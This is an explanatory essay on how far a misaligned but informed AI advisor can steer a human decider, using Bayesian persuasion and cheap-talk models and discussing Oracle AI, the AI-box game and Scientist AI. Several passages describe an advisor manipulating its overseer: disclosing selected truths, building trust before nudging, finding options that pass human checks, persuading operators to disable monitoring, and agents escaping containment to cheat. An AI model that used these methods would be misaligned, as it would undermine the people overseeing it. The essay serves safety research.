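# Can a persuasive, misaligned AI advisor steer a human decider as well as if it acted itself?

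## What keeping an AI in an advisory role is meant to protect against

An AI system has an advisory role when it can only send messages and a human, the decider, chooses the action. A diagnostic program that suggests a treatment to a doctor has this role. The alternative is direct action, which economists call delegation. The AI then makes the choice itself, as a trading program does when it places its own orders. Writers on AI safety have often regarded the advisory role as safer because the decider can refuse to act on the advice. It is hard to say how much safer it is when the advisor is misaligned, meaning that its aim differs partly or wholly from the decider's, and is also better informed than she is and good at persuading her.

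Suppose a manufacturing firm receives a hundred offers from suppliers in a year. Forty would each earn the firm $10,000 and the other sixty would each lose it $10,000. The firm's AI system can tell which are which, but the purchasing manager cannot. The system's training rewarded signed contracts, so it now favours signing every offer. If the firm lets the system sign contracts, it signs all hundred and the firm loses $200,000. If the firm restricts the system to writing recommendations, the manager can turn down any offer before it is signed.

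Her power to refuse should help the firm because she may spot some of the bad offers, and where she cannot, she can still ignore the system and rely on what she knows herself. The result she can expect from ignoring it is her no-advice payoff. Here it is zero because she would sign nothing, since an offer picked blindly loses $2,000 on average (a 40 per cent chance of gaining $10,000 against a 60 per cent chance of losing it).

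### What the advisor gains and what the decider loses

The safety margin is the decider's expected payoff when the AI advises, minus her expected payoff when it acts directly. It measures how much she benefits from restricting the AI to advice. A separate quantity, here called the steering share, measures how far the AI achieves the outcome it wants. It is the AI's gain from advising as a fraction of its gain from acting directly, with both gains measured relative to the no-advice outcome.

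Now suppose the system recommends all forty good offers and thirty of the sixty bad ones. The manager knows it does this but doesn't know which recommendations are bad, and she signs all seventy.

Steering share: (70 − 0) ÷ (100 − 0) = 70 per cent.

Firm's result: (40 × $10,000) − (30 × $10,000) = +$100,000, against $0 with no advice.

The system has achieved most of its aim, and the manager is better off than she would have been alone. The safety margin is $300,000, the difference between a $200,000 loss and a $100,000 gain. An honest advisor would have recommended only the forty good offers and earned the firm $400,000, so she has also missed out on $300,000.

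She has good reason to go along with a system that she knows to be biased. Her probability that an offer is good before she reads the recommendation, her prior, is 40 per cent. Her probability afterwards is her posterior, and Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

P(good, given a recommendation) = P(recommendation, given good) × P(good) ÷ P(recommendation)

The system recommends every good offer and half of the bad ones, so a recommendation arrives with probability 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Her posterior probability that a recommended offer is good is 0.4 ÷ 0.7, about 57 per cent. Signing is worthwhile above 50 per cent, so recommending the forty good contracts alongside the thirty bad ones leads her to sign them all. If the system had recommended all hundred offers, a recommendation would have been equally likely for good and bad ones, so her posterior would have stayed at 40 per cent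 and she would have signed nothing.

| What the system does | What the manager believes | Contracts signed | Firm's result | Steering share | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything itself | (she has no say) | 100 | −$200,000 | 100% | $0 |
| Recommends everything | That it recommends everything | 0 | $0 | 0% | $200,000 |
| Recommends 40 good and 30 bad offers | That it recommends 40 good and 30 bad offers | 70 | +$100,000 | 70% | $300,000 |
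| Recommends everything | That it recommends only good offers | 100 | −$200,000 | 100% | $0 |

In the bottom row, the manager can still refuse, but this doesn't help her because she sees no reason to do so. Her mistake would not last if the losses showed up every month, but it could if they took years to appear or if there were only one contract to sign. The 70 per cent row applies only if the manager knows the system's pattern and the system keeps to it. Economists use the same condition in models of Bayesian persuasion, where an informed sender commits to a rule for disclosing information.

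A low steering share does not guarantee a good result either. If one of the sixty bad offers hid a $5 million liability, an advisor that got only that offer signed would have a steering share of 1 per cent but would leave the firm $5 million worse off than with no advice.

### From Oracle AI to Scientist AI

The literature on advanced AI first called the advisory role "Oracle AI", meaning a superintelligent system that only answers questions. The online forum LessWrong credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in its reference entry *Oracle AI*. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous. Part of the danger was that an oracle could exploit human weaknesses through social engineering, manipulating the people who talk to it.

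Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, adds that people may come to depend on the oracle until it is so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off. Its evidence on social engineering comes from a game in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played an AI locked in a box, and other people played gatekeepers who would earn $10 if they kept him there. He persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of five games. Five games with $10 at stake can't give a reliable success rate, but they show that a person can be talked into releasing the AI even when all they have to do is keep refusing.

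The same paper nonetheless calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs. In one sense this is hard to dispute, because an unrestricted system can also talk to people, while an oracle in a box without manipulators or a manufacturing base has no physical routes of escape. But how much safer the oracle is depends on how much harm it can do by talking. If it can persuade the decider to do nearly everything it would have done itself, it is only slightly safer than a general AI.

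Armstrong also argues in the companion paper that a safe oracle is easier to specify. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want a different autonomous AI, but all of them would accept the same description of a safe oracle as one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The LessWrong entry summarises an opposing argument from a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser. A goal-directed oracle can have a deep impact on the world through its answers alone, so it is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human ones, and anyone who could specify such goals could build a benevolent AI instead. The two positions differ on whether accuracy is enough. In the example of the firm, an advisor could write only true sentences about each supplier and still choose which truths to include. Accuracy in Armstrong's sense would have to cover what the oracle leaves out, which is much harder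 to describe than staying in a box.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a system could answer questions well without becoming an agent. He argued that an intelligent system has to select the few correct beliefs from many wrong ones, which makes it an optimiser with a goal that more computing power and resources would serve. Scientist AI, the current proposal for an advisor without aims, depends on training being able to avoid this. It comes from a group around Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system made of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help scientists with research, help build more capable AI more safely, and serve as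 a guardrail that estimates the harm another AI's proposed action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, users could ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence.

The latest version is a formal argument by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They distinguish their approach from earlier work on oracles, which tried to contain a finished superintelligence; they instead want to train the contained system so that it is unlikely to acquire preferences at all. The training data record most texts as "someone claimed X" rather than "X is true", so the system learns to explain human aims, whereas an ordinary language model would learn to imitate them. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release, a property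 they call consequence-invariance.

From this, Bengio and colleagues derive an upper bound of C × R on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of predictors whose answers are about equally far from the correct posterior. C is the largest factor by which training can raise such a fraction. The bound is reassuring only if both numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute either one directly in practice. They argue that R is small because serious harm requires many false answers that fit together. In their example, a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies would have to pass 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error of this kind, and the errors were independent, the probability of a predictor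 making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. This figure only illustrates the reasoning, and the theorem does not assume independence.

For an advisor, that argument applies best to harm that takes many answers. This fits the chatbot, and it would also fit a slow campaign to make operators disable their monitoring, which the 2026 paper counts among its harmful events. The argument offers much less reassurance where one wrong answer about one very large contract would be enough. Scientist AI is also still a design. The step that converts raw texts into attributed claims has a list of requirements but no completed algorithm, and tests of the central assumptions are left to future work. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and to use them first as a guardrail on other companies' systems.

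If the project succeeds, the advisor will have no aim of its own, so there will be no steering share to measure. The advisors people consult today are trained differently. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes how the leading systems learn to imitate human text and then to earn users' approval, which may produce unwanted goals and behavior ranging from flattery to deception. Bengio's September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, cites recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. Those agents were acting directly, so the incidents are a reason to worry about delegation but don't show what the same systems would achieve if they could only advise.

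### Four ways for an advisor to become more capable

"A more capable advisor" can mean several things, and they do not all affect the decider in the same way.

The advisor can have better information. The purchasing manager earns her $100,000 only because the system can tell good offers from bad. If it couldn't, her posterior would stay at 40 per cent whatever it recommended, and she would sign nothing. Information therefore gives the advisor its influence and the decider her reason to listen, and both can gain as that information improves.

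An advisor can also gain influence by sending more messages and fitting them better to their reader. Armstrong's companion paper compares an oracle to a committee of extremely convincing people who work together at high speed and can guess each listener's weaknesses. (One of its remedies is to let the oracle answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined".) In the firm, the advisor might write ten memos about one offer, each in the terms that the manager finds most persuasive. If all ten rest on the same facts, the other nine should move her no further than the first did. Any influence the advisor gains from them comes from her mistakes in weighing evidence.

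An advisor can also search more widely. So far, the hundred offers just arrived. An advisor that looks for suppliers itself could go through a hundred thousand and bring the manager the few that pass all her checks but are still bad for the firm, without telling her anything false about them. Armstrong describes an oracle that hands over brilliant technology containing a "poison pill" that nobody can detect. Bengio and colleagues, in their 2025 proposal, compare the problem to Go, where AI systems found strategies that the best human players had not foreseen; people have some defences against manipulation by other people, but an AI may find methods that these defences do not cover.

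The last kind of capability is a long record of good advice. The 2025 proposal warns that a rogue AI might build considerable trust with someone before it begins to manipulate them, and that the manipulation could be as slight as a nudge when the person is hesitating between two actions. A record is also the most natural evidence for a decider to use, and a manager who has seen two hundred sound recommendations can reasonably sign the next one with less scrutiny. Armstrong suggests asking the oracle questions that people could answer themselves given enough time, then randomly choosing which answers to verify after it has given them, so that it cannot behave well only on the tests. This gives a fair estimate of the system's reliability on questions of that sort. It is weaker evidence of how the system would advise on a contract a hundred times larger than any before it, which the system can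 recognise as exceptional without knowing anything about the tests.

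## Theory: how far an informed advisor can steer someone who reasons correctly

In the example of the purchasing manager, the AI system recommended forty good offers and thirty bad ones, and she signed all seventy. If it had recommended forty bad offers alongside the forty good ones, her posterior probability that each recommended offer was good would have been exactly 50 per cent, and she would still have expected to lose nothing by signing. With one more bad offer, the probability would have fallen below 50 per cent and she would have signed nothing. The system can therefore get a manager who knows its pattern to sign at most eighty contracts. Its steering share is then 80 per cent, and the firm earns $0, the same as with no advice, because forty gains of $10,000 cancel forty losses.

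*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a general solution to this kind of problem. The decider in its model knows the advisor's disclosure rule, knows that the advisor chose it to influence her, and applies Bayes' rule without error, so the advisor can steer her only by controlling what information she receives.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge scores 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent (the model assumes she convicts at exactly 50 per cent). The prosecutor scores 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

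The prosecutor cannot lie, because the law obliges him to report the full outcome of his investigation, but he designs that investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), the prosecutor first chooses a disclosure rule, which specifies how likely each message is in each state of the world (guilty or innocent). The judge sees the rule. Chance then determines whether the defendant is guilty and which message the rule produces, and the judge reads the message and gives her verdict.

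Suppose thirty of a hundred defendants are guilty. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the thirty guilty ones if an investigation uncovers the whole truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that reports "guilty" for all thirty guilty defendants and for thirty of the seventy innocent ones (a probability of 3/7 for each). Half of the sixty people reported as guilty are guilty, so the judge convicts all sixty, although she knows that seventy of the hundred are innocent.

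| Arrangement | Convictions | Judge's verdicts that are right | Steering share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Advice that reveals everything | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| The prosecutor's best disclosure rule | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| The prosecutor gives the verdicts himself | 100% | 30% | 100% |

The safety margin is 40 percentage points, the difference between being right 70 per cent of the time and 30 per cent. The prosecutor's advice doesn't change the judge's accuracy, but thirty innocent defendants now go to prison, instead of thirty guilty ones going free. This judge considers the two kinds of error equally bad; one who thought imprisoning the innocent was worse would require a probability of guilt above 50 per cent before convicting.

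### How to find the advisor's best disclosure rule

The number of possible investigations is enormous, but Kamenica and Gentzkow found a way to avoid searching through them. Whatever rule the prosecutor picks, the judge's posteriors must average out to her prior. Under his best rule, she has a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4 and a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6:

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

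They also proved the converse, that some disclosure rule can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior. The prosecutor can therefore choose the posteriors he would like the judge to have and work backwards to the rule:

P(message, given state) = P(state, given message) × P(message) ÷ P(state)

For the message "guilty" and an innocent defendant, this is 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7, which gives the 3/7 above.

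A graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's probability of guilt shows which posteriors to choose. The payoff is 0 for probabilities below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward. If a rule splits the judge's belief between two points, the prosecutor's average payoff lies on the straight line joining them, directly above the prior. For a prior below 0.5, the highest such line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), so the best posteriors are 0 and 0.5. The line's height is twice the prior, so a prior of 0.3 gives the prosecutor an average payoff of 0.6. The highest average payoffs for all possible priors form the concave envelope, which is the lowest concave curve that never dips below the original graph. Its height at a given prior is the highest average payoff the advisor can get.

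The method is older than the judge example. Kamenica traces it to work that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler did in the 1960s for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which worried that American negotiating tactics might reveal the nature of the American arsenal to the Soviets.

Two features of the prosecutor's rule hold in many other cases. First, when the judge acquits, she is certain that the defendant is innocent. If she were acquitting some guilty defendants, the prosecutor could move them into the "guilty" pile, which would add convictions and make that pile more convincing. Second, when she convicts, she is exactly undecided between convicting and acquitting. If she were any more confident of guilt, he could add more innocent defendants to the pile and she would still convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a car salesman who tells some customers that a car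 is wrong for them. His candour makes the remaining customers more willing to buy, ideally by just enough that they do.

With two states of the world, anyone can find the envelope with a ruler, but larger problems are harder. Kamenica's review reports a result by Shaddin Dughmi and Haifeng Xu that computing the advisor's exact maximum is intractable in general. This gives the decider little protection, because they also show that a practical algorithm can find an almost optimal disclosure rule for the advisor if the decider will follow a recommendation that is very slightly worse for her than her best action.

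### Steering share and safety margin at other priors

The same reasoning applies to any prior probability of guilt p below one half. The judge convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so at least half of the defendants she convicts must be guilty. Since a fraction p of all defendants are guilty, she convicts at most a fraction 2p, and the prosecutor can reach that limit. Without advice she would convict no one, and if the prosecutor decided the cases himself he would convict everyone, so his steering share is 2p.

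The judge is right with probability 1 − p when she acquits everyone, and also with probability 1 − p when she follows the prosecutor's advice. If he gives the verdicts himself, they are right with probability p. The safety margin is therefore

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

As the prior rises from 10 to 49 per cent, the steering share rises from 20 to 98 per cent and the margin shrinks from 80 percentage points to 2. The margin reaches zero at a prior of 50 per cent, where the decider is most unsure.

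At a prior of 49 per cent, the prosecutor's advice still leaves the judge no worse off than judging alone. Judging alone is only slightly better for her than letting the prosecutor decide: she would be right 51 per cent of the time by acquitting everyone and 49 per cent of the time by letting him convict everyone. An honest advisor with the same knowledge, however, would make her right every time. Once the prior reaches 50 per cent, she convicts by default. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) point out that the prosecutor then has nothing to gain from any disclosure rule. The steering share is undefined in that case because direct action would gain him nothing either.

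Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication would give the advisor a larger gain, so 2p is a ceiling for any advisor facing such a judge, even if the advisor can lie. A prosecutor who could not commit to a disclosure rule would do much worse, since the judge would ignore him and always acquit, as *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) notes.

### Why the decider cannot expect to lose from listening

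The judge's accuracy never fell below its no-advice level of 70 per cent, because a decider who knows the disclosure rule and updates correctly can always expect at least her no-advice payoff.

The proof is short. Let a₀ be the action she would choose on her prior alone. After any message m, she picks the action with the highest expected payoff, and a₀ is still among her options, so

max over a of E[u(a), given m] ≥ E[u(a₀), given m]

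We average both sides over all the messages the rule can produce, weighting each by its probability. The left side becomes her expected payoff with advice. The right side becomes E[u(a₀)], her payoff without advice, because her posteriors average to her prior.

*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves the same point with the same two steps and describes it as a simple case of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the theorem in full. All Bayesian deciders, whatever their priors and loss functions, weakly prefer one source of information to another exactly when adding noise to the first would reproduce the second. Adding enough noise to any advice makes it as uninformative as silence, so all such deciders weakly prefer advice to silence.

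The floor depends on several assumptions:

- She knows the disclosure rule. The purchasing manager who wrongly believed that the system recommended only good offers signed all hundred and lost $200,000.
- She updates correctly. Someone who overreacts to evidence can do worse with some information than with none, as *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) shows.
- Her prior is accurate. Suppose the manager thinks that forty of the hundred offers are good when only twenty are. The system recommends every good offer and two-thirds of the bad ones. By her reckoning, a recommended offer is good with probability 50 per cent, so she signs. In fact she has signed twenty good contracts and about fifty-three bad ones, and the firm loses about $333,000 where silence would have cost it nothing.
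- The advice changes her beliefs and nothing else. Kamenica and Gentzkow exclude payments and every other influence on the decider's payoffs. Their model therefore has no threats, no advice that takes a week to read, and no advisor that removes an option while she is considering it.
- She decides alone.

A wrong prior exposes the decider to losses and also gives the advisor new ways to steer him. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* considers a politician who designs a policy trial, hoping to make a bureaucrat work harder on the policy. If the two share a prior, no trial raises the bureaucrat's average effort. If their priors differ, some trial almost always benefits the politician, according to Kamenica's summary of the result, even when the bureaucrat is already mistaken in the direction the politician likes.

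The last assumption, that she decides alone, matters for institutions that rely on committees. Suppose three directors vote by majority on a project, and one of three equally likely scenarios will come true. Each director gains $150,000 in her own scenario and loses $100,000 in either of the others. Without advice, each expects to lose about $17,000, so they reject the project. An advisor that wants approval learns the true scenario and commits to ruling out one of the two false ones at random. The two directors whose scenarios remain then each have an equal chance of gaining $150,000 or losing $100,000, so they outvote the third and the project passes every time. The advisor's steering share is 100 per cent. Before the advisor speaks, each director expects to lose about $17,000 under this procedure, even though all three reason correctly and the advisor says nothing false.

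The floor also only compares having advice with having none, holding the decider's prior fixed. Learning something on her own before the advisor speaks can lower her expected payoff, because the advisor may respond by telling her less. In one game in *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020), a decider who starts at 50 per cent expects a payoff of 1. A weak preliminary test that moves her to 45 or 55 per cent with equal probability cuts that to 0.875.

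### A better-informed advisor

The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model can find out for certain whether a defendant is guilty. A less capable prosecutor might judge each case correctly with probability q, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The model still applies, because we can treat the prosecutor's best judgment as the state of the world and ask how much of that judgment the prosecutor reveals.

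If 300 of 1,000 defendants are guilty, a prosecutor with an accuracy of 0.8 reads 240 of the guilty and 140 of the innocent as guilty. If he passed on only these 380 names, the judge would convict them all with some confidence to spare, because they include 100 more guilty people than innocent ones. The prosecutor can therefore add cases he reads as innocent until that surplus is gone. There are 620 of those, 60 guilty and 560 innocent, so each one he adds reduces the surplus by an average of 500 ÷ 620, or about 0.81. He can add 124, for a total of 504 convictions.

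| Accuracy q | Read as guilty (guilty + innocent) | Surplus of guilty | Cases added | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 180 + 280 | none | none | 0% |
| 0.7 | 210 + 210 | 0 | 0 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 240 + 140 | 100 | 124 | 50.4% |
| 0.9 | 270 + 70 | 200 | 220 | 56% |
| 1 | 300 + 0 | 300 | 300 | 60% |

When q is at least 0.7, the conviction rate is (0.42q − 0.21) ÷ (0.5q − 0.15). Below 0.7, even the prosecutor's strongest evidence leaves the judge more inclined to acquit, so he has no influence. This threshold equals the judge's accuracy when she acquits everyone, so an advisor must read cases at least as accurately as her default guess to influence her at all. The advisor's influence jumps sharply at the threshold, and further improvements in accuracy add less and less.

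The judge gains nothing from any of this, since she is right 70 per cent of the time in every row. The safety margin also stays at 40 points. But an honest advisor of accuracy 0.9 would make her right 90 per cent of the time, so her loss from misalignment, measured against honest advice, grows with the advisor's capability. Ichihashi (2019), in *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion*, proves the general result for a decider with two actions. If the advisor wants the same action in every state, the decider's payoff equals her no-advice payoff however much the advisor knows. Restricting such an advisor's access to data would reduce its steering share without helping her.

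If the advisor is only partly misaligned, it can sometimes steer the decider as well as if it acted itself. Another of Ichihashi's examples has three equally likely states. In terms of contracts, both parties gain 1 from a third of them, the advisor gains 1 and the decider loses 1 from another third, and both lose 1 from the rest. The advisor recommends everything in the first two groups without saying which is which. A recommended contract then has a 50 per cent chance of being good for the decider, and she signs. The advisor would have signed the same contracts itself, so its steering share is 100 per cent and the safety margin is zero. On average she breaks even, as she would by signing nothing. The advisory role does not protect her here, because an advisor that also rejects the contracts that harm them both does her no damage on average when it acts directly.

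In this case, limiting what the advisor knows does help the decider. If the advisor can learn only whether a contract belongs to the group that benefits both, it gains nothing by recommending any others. Her expected payoff rises from zero to 1/3 per contract, and the advisor's steering share falls to 50 per cent.

Even an advisor with a strong bias may disclose everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a lobbyist whose preferred policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed extreme. If the best policy has more than half the weight, the lobbyist's optimal study reveals the whole truth, however far out the extreme lies, and the politician adopts the policy she would have chosen with full knowledge. The lobbyist commissions no study if the best policy has less than half the weight. The result depends on the shape of the advisor's payoff. If the payoff is convex in the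 decider's beliefs, the advisor gains from spreading those beliefs as widely as possible, which means telling her everything.

### Demanding more certainty before acting

A judge who convicts at 50 per cent treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Most dangerous decisions are not like that. Suppose the decider approves an action only when her probability that it is justified is at least t, and that her prior p is lower than t. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) gives the standard result that the advisor does best by leaving her with a posterior of either 0 or exactly t. If x is the share of requests she approves, her posteriors average to her prior only if

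x × t + (1 − x) × 0 = p, so x = p ÷ t

Under any disclosure rule, the advisor can get the decider to approve at most a fraction p/t of requests, because only a fraction p of all requests are justified and at least a fraction t of the ones she approves must be justified.

For a judge who convicts at 90 per cent, the cap on convictions falls from 60 per cent to 33 per cent. The cap is much lower for actions that are rarely justified. Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and must ask an operator before it switches off a safety valve. Switching it off is justified once in a thousand requests, and the operator approves only if she is at least 95 per cent sure it is justified. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are justified and she approves at most 105. With direct control of the valve, the system could switch it off all 100,000 times. This is the formal case for requiring human sign-off on rare,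 dangerous acts. The system can't get more approvals by being better informed or more eloquent, because so few requests are justified.

The threshold should follow from the stakes. If approving a justified request gains G and approving an unjustified one loses L, approval is worthwhile when her probability is at least

t = L ÷ (L + G)

Compared with letting the advisor act directly on every request, the safety margin is (L + G) × (t − p) per request. In the firm, each bad contract lost as much as a good one earned, so t was one half. If each bad contract lost $90,000 instead, t would be 90 per cent. A well-informed manager would then sign about forty-four contracts and break even, while a system with signing authority would lose the firm $5 million. A larger loss from each bad contract lowers the advisor's steering share and widens the safety margin.

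A threshold set too low gives much weaker protection. The operator's 95 per cent threshold is right if the plant loses 19 times as much from wrongly closing a valve as it gains from rightly closing one. About five of the 105 requests she approves are unjustified. If the plant instead loses 1,000 times the gain on each of those five, it loses about 5,000 units to gain 100, and the operator would have done better to refuse every request. The cap limits how often the advisor gets its way, but when each mistake is this harmful, even rare mistakes cause a large loss.

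Limiting the number of approvals can also help, because it can give the advisor a reason to reveal which approvals would do the most good. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) studies this effect with a sender who wants the receiver to take an action more often than the receiver would like, but who still prefers the action when it suits the state of the world. Suppose the firm allows its manager only forty signatures a year, and the system wants as many contracts as possible but slightly prefers good ones. It would then recommend exactly the forty good offers, and the firm would earn $400,000. A system that didn't care which contracts she signed would have no reason to do this. The theorem covers worlds with two states and two actions, so it applies better to simple approvals than to complicated plans.

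The decider's own checks have a similar effect, even when they are poor. Suppose the judge has a free test of guilt that is right 60 per cent of the time and independent of the prosecutor's evidence. Without the prosecutor, the test would be useless to her, because a positive result raises her probability of guilt from 30 to only 39 per cent and she would still acquit everyone. But the prosecutor's old rule raises that probability to exactly 50 per cent, so a negative test would now make her acquit. His best response is to raise it to 60 per cent, so that a negative result lowers it only to 50 per cent and she still convicts. He can then win at most 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 50 per cent, of cases. The judge is now right 80 per cent of the time, up from 70, although the test never changes a verdict. The safety margin grows from 40 to 50 points. The decider does not always gain, however. According to Kamenica's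 review, when checking is costly, the possibility of a check never helps the advisor, but it can either help or hurt the decider.

### An advisor that answers many questions at once

The judge faces one question about one defendant, but an AI advisor may answer hundreds of related questions in a single report. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends the model to such cases. The state of the world is a string of n bits, each 0 or 1. The human guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI sees the whole string and scores a point for each bit the human guesses to be 1, correctly or not. As before, the AI commits to a disclosure rule that the human knows.

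With one bit and a 30 per cent chance of a 1, this is the prosecutor and judge example. With many independent bits, the AI can apply the prosecutor's rule to each bit separately, which leaves the human either certain that the bit is 0 or exactly undecided. She then scores the same as she would have without the AI. Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the bits are independent, no rule that is optimal for the AI improves her score.

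The human can gain when the bits are correlated, since a message that is convincing about one bit may reveal more about another than is good for the AI. To bound this gain, Yachbes and Tardos add the two players' scores. If a bit is 1, a guess of 1 earns both players a point. If it is 0, exactly one of them scores, whatever the guess. The combined expected score is therefore at most n plus the expected number of 1s, so each point the AI is guaranteed beyond a certain level lowers the human's maximum gain by one point.

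They then show that the AI can always score well. It draws a second string at random from the prior and shows the human both strings without revealing which is real. Each is equally likely to be real to her, so she guesses 1 wherever either string has a 1, assuming ties go the AI's way. If every bit has a 30 per cent chance of being 1, the chance that at least one string has a 1 in a given place is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 per cent. The AI's best steering share is therefore between 51 and 60 per cent, however the bits depend on one another. By the rule for combined scores, the human is right between 70 and 79 per cent of the time when the AI achieves that share.

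Yachbes and Tardos show that, for arbitrary probabilities, a human who would score R₀ without advice scores at most (n + R₀) ÷ 2 when the AI follows an optimal rule. The advice therefore closes at most half the gap between her score alone and a perfect score of n. Since she can always get half the bits right on average by guessing, her score with advice is also at most 3/2 of her score without it. The limit is tighter when the bits are nearly independent. If every string is at least 95 per cent as likely as it would be under independence, the human gains at most 5 per cent of n, or half a bit in a string of ten.

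Nobody yet knows whether any case reaches 3/2. Yachbes and Tardos construct an example with six bits in which the human would score 3.1 alone and scores 3.9 with advice, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. But 3.9 is her best result among the rules that are optimal for the AI. The AI scores 5 with this rule, and it could also score 5 by saying nothing, because five of the six bits are equally likely to be 1 or 0 and the model allows ties to be broken in the AI's favor. So the AI has no reason to prefer the rule that helps her. If it entered the guesses itself, it would make every one of them 1, and she would score 2.9. Her safety margin over letting the AI act is therefore between 0.2 and 1.0 bits out of six, depending on which optimal rule the AI uses.

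These results limit how much a misaligned advisor's advice can help the human, but not how much it can harm her. In the model, she never scores less than R₀, but only because she knows the disclosure rule and updates correctly. The 3/2 bound does not protect someone who does neither.

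## Theory: advisors who cannot bind themselves to a disclosure rule

The prosecutor won 60 per cent of his cases because the judge knew his disclosure rule. Suppose instead that he decides what to report after seeing the evidence, and nobody can check it. If the judge convicted everyone he called guilty, he would call all hundred defendants guilty, so she ignores him and his steering share drops to zero. She is right 70 per cent of the time in both cases, so his commitment to the rule wins him convictions without making her more accurate.

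Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it, nobody can verify it, and the sender cannot commit to a disclosure rule. A chatbot's opinion on something the user cannot check is cheap talk. Cheap talk can still carry information if the advisor and the decider partly want the same thing, or if two different messages serve the advisor equally well.

### An advisor that always wants a little more

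*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. Suppose a manager must decide how much of a $1 million budget to spend on a project. The best amount, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 (in millions of dollars). The AI system knows θ but wants her to spend b more than that, and she knows b. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between actual spending and their own ideal amount.

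If b is 0.1 and she took the system's figures literally, it would report every figure $100,000 too high. If she deducted $100,000 to correct for this, it would add $200,000 instead. Exact figures therefore can't be credible here, but rough categories can. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone, the advisor divides the range of possible values into intervals and reports only which one contains θ.

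With b at 0.1, the system reports "low" when θ is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The manager spends the midpoint of the reported interval, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When θ is 0.3, the system's ideal amount is 0.4, halfway between those two, so it likes them equally. It prefers 0.15 when θ is lower and 0.65 when θ is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

A smaller bias allows more intervals. Their number N must satisfy 2N(N − 1)b < 1, and the manager's average loss is

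1 ÷ (12N²) + b²(N² − 1) ÷ 3

For a bias of 0.1, N is 2 and she loses 1/48 + 0.01, or about 0.031. If the system spends the money itself, it always overspends by b and she loses b², which is 0.010. With no advice she would spend 0.5 and lose 1/12, about 0.083. The table uses the most informative equilibrium at each bias. (The system's own loss is hers plus b² when it advises and zero when it acts, which gives the steering share.)

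| Bias b | Intervals | Her loss with advice | Her loss with direct action | Safety margin | Steering share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | −0.0032 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | −0.021 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | +0.007 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.250 | +0.167 | 0% |

The safety margin is negative at the two smaller biases. The manager would do better to let the system spend the money, because a fixed overspend hurts her less than losing the detail that the system can't credibly pass on. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a decider should prefer delegation to communication as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In this example, delegation is better up to a bias of about 0.29, while advice stops carrying any information at 0.25. The advisory role therefore protects her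 only when she knows the bias is so large that she ignores the advice, which then neither helps nor harms her.

Dessein also finds that keeping a right of veto typically leaves the decider worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. That exception is the relevant case for an AI system whose aims might be far from its operator's.

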